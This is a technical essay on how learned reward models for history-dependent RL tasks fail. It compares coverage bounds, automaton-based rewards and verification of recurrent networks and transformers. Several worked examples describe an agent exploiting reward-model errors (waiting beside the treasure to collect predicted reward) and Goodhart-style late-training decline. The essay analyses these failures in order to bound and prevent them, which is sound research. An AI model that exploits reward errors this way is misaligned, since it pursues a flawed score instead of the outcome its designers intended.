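Training changes which trajectories the agent produces, so a reward model with a low error rate on sampled trajectories may have a high one on later trajectories. Suppose a model predicts the right return for every trajectory except those in which the agent waits beside the treasure without the key. Waiting has a true return of 0, but the model predicts 10. Waiting makes up one in 10,000 trajectories in the data, and the best other behaviour has a return of 5.

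| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Mean squared error on the data | 0.0001 × 10² = 0.01 |
| Comparisons predicted correctly | at least 99.98% |
| Return the trained agent expects | 10 |
| Return it gets | 0 |
| Return it could have had | 5 |

The model would pass almost any test on recorded data, and the agent trained on it would lose everything.

What is missing is a measure of how far the agent's behaviour departs from the data. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a coverage ratio. For each trajectory, they divide its probability under the policy of interest by its probability in the data, and take the largest result. Call this C. The model's error in a policy's average return is then at most

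√(C × mean squared error on the data).

An agent that always waits has C = 1/0.0001 = 10,000, so the limit is √(10,000 × 0.01) = 10, which equals the overestimate in the example. To bring the limit below 0.5, the mean squared error would have to fall from 0.01 to below 0.000025. If the data contained no waiting at all, C would be infinite and no test on those data could limit the loss.

The damage may appear only late in training. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and Griffin (2023) found in a wide range of environments that optimising an imperfect reward often raises the true return at first and then lowers it. They also give an early-stopping rule that provably avoids the decline. In the example, an agent might first learn to fetch the key and only later discover that waiting yields more reward.

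A learned automaton has the same weakness as a learned network unless it is exactly right. An automaton that misclassifies 1% of random sequences may misclassify every sequence that a trained agent produces.

### A network that reads the automaton's state

*RLAF* (Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues, 2025) combines a given automaton with a learned reward. The automaton ranks trajectories mainly by how many subgoals the agent completed in the right order, and secondarily by how close it came to the next one. A reward model learns from these rankings, so nobody has to choose the size of each reward by hand. The reward model takes the environment's state, the action and the automaton's state as input.

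A theorem shows that an agent trained this way is nearly optimal for the true history-dependent objective. But the automaton supplies all the memory, so the theorem doesn't show that a monolithic network could learn what to remember. The theorem also assumes that the rankings agree with the true returns by a clear margin, that the reward model can express the right ordering, that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and that training has made the predicted returns accurate for most trajectories in the data.

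The guarantee depends mostly on that last assumption, which the training method doesn't ensure. The loss is zero once the model scores every preferred trajectory above its rival by a set margin, say 1. Suppose three outcomes have true returns of 0, 1 and 10, and the model predicts 0, 1.5 and 2.5. The order is right and the loss is zero. But if the agent must choose between the middle outcome for certain and an even chance of the worst or the best, it makes the wrong choice. The gamble has a true expected return of 5, compared with 1 for the certain outcome, but the model's predictions give 1.25 for the gamble and 1.5 for the certain outcome, so the agent turns the gamble down.

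Another problem is that the assumption covers only trajectories in the data, while the proof requires accurate returns on the trajectories that the trained agent and the best policy produce. Alinejad and colleagues add a term to the result for any remaining error, but they don't bound that term. In the waiting example, it would be as large as the whole loss.

### What theory promises without an automaton

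Some theorems cover rewards that depend on the whole trajectory without using an automaton. In *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021) study an agent that learns only whether each episode was a success. The probability of success is a logistic function of a weighted sum of known trajectory features, with weights unknown to the agent. Under these assumptions, the agent's total shortfall over N episodes grows roughly with √N, as it does with graded episodes.

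*Dueling RL* (2021) is in the same line of work but uses comparisons of trajectories. Elahi and colleagues proved a bound for grades that contains a factor of exp(8B), where B limits the size of the weights. The factor is about 3,000 for B = 1 and nearly 9 million for B = 2. In their experiments, they replaced the theoretical margin of error with a much smaller one and searched only for policies without memory, so the theorem doesn't cover the agents they tested.

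A linear model can represent a temporal rule if someone supplies the rule as a feature. But Chatterji and colleagues can guarantee a fast algorithm only if each feature is a sum of contributions from single steps and the agent can explore well enough.

Such sums can't express the treasure rule, even if each step's contribution may depend on when the step occurs. Suppose an episode has four steps, and at each step the agent visits the key room (k), visits the treasure room (t) or stays in the hall (n).

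| Sequence | Treasure after key? |
|---|---|
| k, t, n, n | Yes |
| n, n, k, t | Yes |
| k, n, k, n | No |
| n, t, n, t | No |

In each slot, the two successes together contain the same entries as the two failures. The successes therefore have the same total score as the failures, so they cannot both score higher than both failures.

Zhan and colleagues do not assume that the reward is linear. It can be any function of the trajectory from a class that the designer chooses, such as the functions a given network can compute. Their algorithm takes a fixed set of comparisons and keeps every reward function in the class that fits them almost as well as the best one does. It then picks the policy with the best worst-case return over these functions, measured relative to a reference such as the recorded behaviour. This solves the waiting problem, because if no labelled trajectory shows the agent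 waiting, some of the remaining functions give waiting a return of 0 and the algorithm avoids it.

This is the nearest thing to a guarantee for a monolithic model, and its conditions are demanding. The class must contain the judge's true reward function. Zhan and colleagues also describe the search for the cautious policy as computationally hard in general and suggest an approximation for practical use. The number of comparisons needed grows with three quantities:

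- **How decisive the judge is.** When two returns differ greatly, the judge almost always gives the same answer, which reveals little about the size of the difference. With the Bradley-Terry model, this contributes a factor of about 26 if returns range from 0 to 1, and about 22,600 if they range from 0 to 5.
- **How large the class is.** There are 157,464 ways to fill in a three-state machine with three events and yes-or-no outputs, and the theorem depends on the logarithm of that number, about 12. For a linear model, the corresponding term is roughly proportional to the number of weights. Preference Transformer, which isn't linear, has 2.9 million.
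- **How well the data cover the target policy.** Suppose the recorded agent chose between two actions at random, and the target policy always takes one particular action. At each step, the target is twice as likely as the data to take that action. Over 20 steps, C is 2²⁰, more than a million.

The claim that automata need fewer labels can be stated precisely in terms of the size of the class of reward functions. If a small automaton can express the judge's rule and the labelling function is correct, the theorem requires far fewer comparisons. Coverage can't get worse either, because a smaller class contains fewer wrong reward functions for the data to rule out.

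Zhan and colleagues prove that good single-step coverage is not enough in their setting, even if the true reward is a sum of per-step rewards. *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still assumes coverage of whole trajectories and calls it essential. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, need only single-step coverage, but they assume that the true reward is such a sum and that one memoryless policy produced all the data. Zhan and colleagues' negative result allows the two trajectories in a pair to come from different sources.

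Under those assumptions, Ren and Xie find that learning from one label per trajectory requires a number of trajectories that grows with the fourth power of the episode length. With a reward at every step, the best known lower bound grows with the third power. The extra factor is the episode length, so it is 100 for 100-step episodes.

Learning can take far more labelled trajectories when the return isn't a sum. Suppose each of an episode's 20 steps offers a correct action and a mistake, and the judge approves only episodes without a mistake. Random behaviour succeeds about once in a million episodes, and a failure doesn't show which step was wrong. Ren and Xie prove that the number of labelled trajectories needed can double with every additional step. With 100,000 trajectories, for any method there is a task of this kind where its success rate is on average at least 20 percentage points below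 the best policy's.

An automaton wouldn't help here. The learner in this theorem already has the rule that one mistake spoils the episode, which amounts to having a two-state automaton. It lacks the predicate "this action is a mistake". Either a correct labelling function or labels for single steps would remove the difficulty.

Judges may also be wrong in ways that don't average out. *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Ni and Lai, 2026) lets an adversary flip a limited number of comparisons. The agent's total shortfall then includes a penalty proportional to the number of flips, which is 20 times larger for an agent that optimizes only for its worst 5% of episodes. But the reward is again a sum over steps with known features, so this protection doesn't yet extend to rewards that depend on a memory the model has to discover.

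### Checking a trained network

One could also train a network without any guarantee and verify the result. This is sometimes easy. The hand-built recurrent network for the key and the treasure uses

new h = h + ReLU(k − h), reward = ReLU(g + new h − 1),

where k is 1 in the key room and g is 1 in the treasure room. As long as the agent hasn't visited the key room, k is 0. If h is also 0, the new h is 0 + ReLU(0 − 0) = 0, so h remains 0 for ever. The reward is then ReLU(g − 1), which is 0 because g is never more than 1. This proves that the network never rewards an agent without the key, however long the episode.

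The proof works because it identifies a set of hidden states that the network cannot leave without a key. For a trained LSTM, a verifier would have to find such a set among vectors of real numbers. It could start with a small region around the "no key" states and calculate every state that a keyless step might reach. If those states all lie inside the region, the property holds for sequences of any length. If the region instead grows by 1% per step, it is 2.7 times as wide after 100 steps and 145 times as wide after 500, and the proof eventually fails. No proof could succeed for the Key model whose memory drifted, because the property was false for that model.

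Transformers have no such state to follow from step to step. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, prove that two basic questions about them are intractable in the worst case: whether a given transformer accepts any string at all, and whether two transformers accept the same strings. For transformers with fixed numerical precision, both problems are EXPSPACE-complete, which means that any general method needs, in the worst case, memory that grows exponentially with the size of the transformer. For finite automata, a computer can answer the first question by searching for a path to an accepting state, and the second by searching pairs of states.

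Transformers can be hard to verify because they can be so compact. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that some languages have a small transformer but need an exponentially larger LTL formula or recurrent network. The smallest automaton can be doubly exponentially larger. For a transformer of size n, that means growth like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which exceeds four billion at n = 5. They also prove that any fixed-precision transformer can be converted into an LTL formula that is at most exponentially larger, so verification is possible in principle. A particular trained transformer may be much easier to verify than the worst case.

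Verification is also harder when the input is a camera image. To check a property such as "never reward the treasure without the key", a verifier needs a way to identify which images show the agent at the key. Someone therefore has to supply a labelling function, even though the network was trained without one.

### The guarantees compared

| Guarantee | Condition | Given automaton | Learned automaton | Monolithic network |
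|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule has a stated meaning at every length | Correct labels | Yes | Yes, but it may not be the judge's rule | No |
| Q-learning finds the best policy for the reward | Finitely many states, all actions tried again and again | Yes | Yes, for the learned reward | Not from the proof for finite tables |
| A computer can calculate the probability of success | Known dynamics, correct labels | Yes | Yes, for the learned rule | Estimates from simulation, for the network's own score |
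| Learning recovers the judge's rule exactly | Consistent judge who can check a whole machine, known events and rewards | Not needed | Yes, with REMAP | None of the theorems above gives this |
| Few errors on trajectories like those tested | Enough fresh labels | Depends on the labels and the author | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's loss is limited, given a fixed set of comparisons | True reward in the class, good coverage, cautious planning | Reward needs no learning | Yes, with fewer comparisons if the class is small | Yes in theory, but hard to compute |
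| A computer can check a property for all trajectories | Property stated in known predicates | Yes, by searching the states | Yes, by searching the states | Sometimes; intractable in the worst case for transformers |
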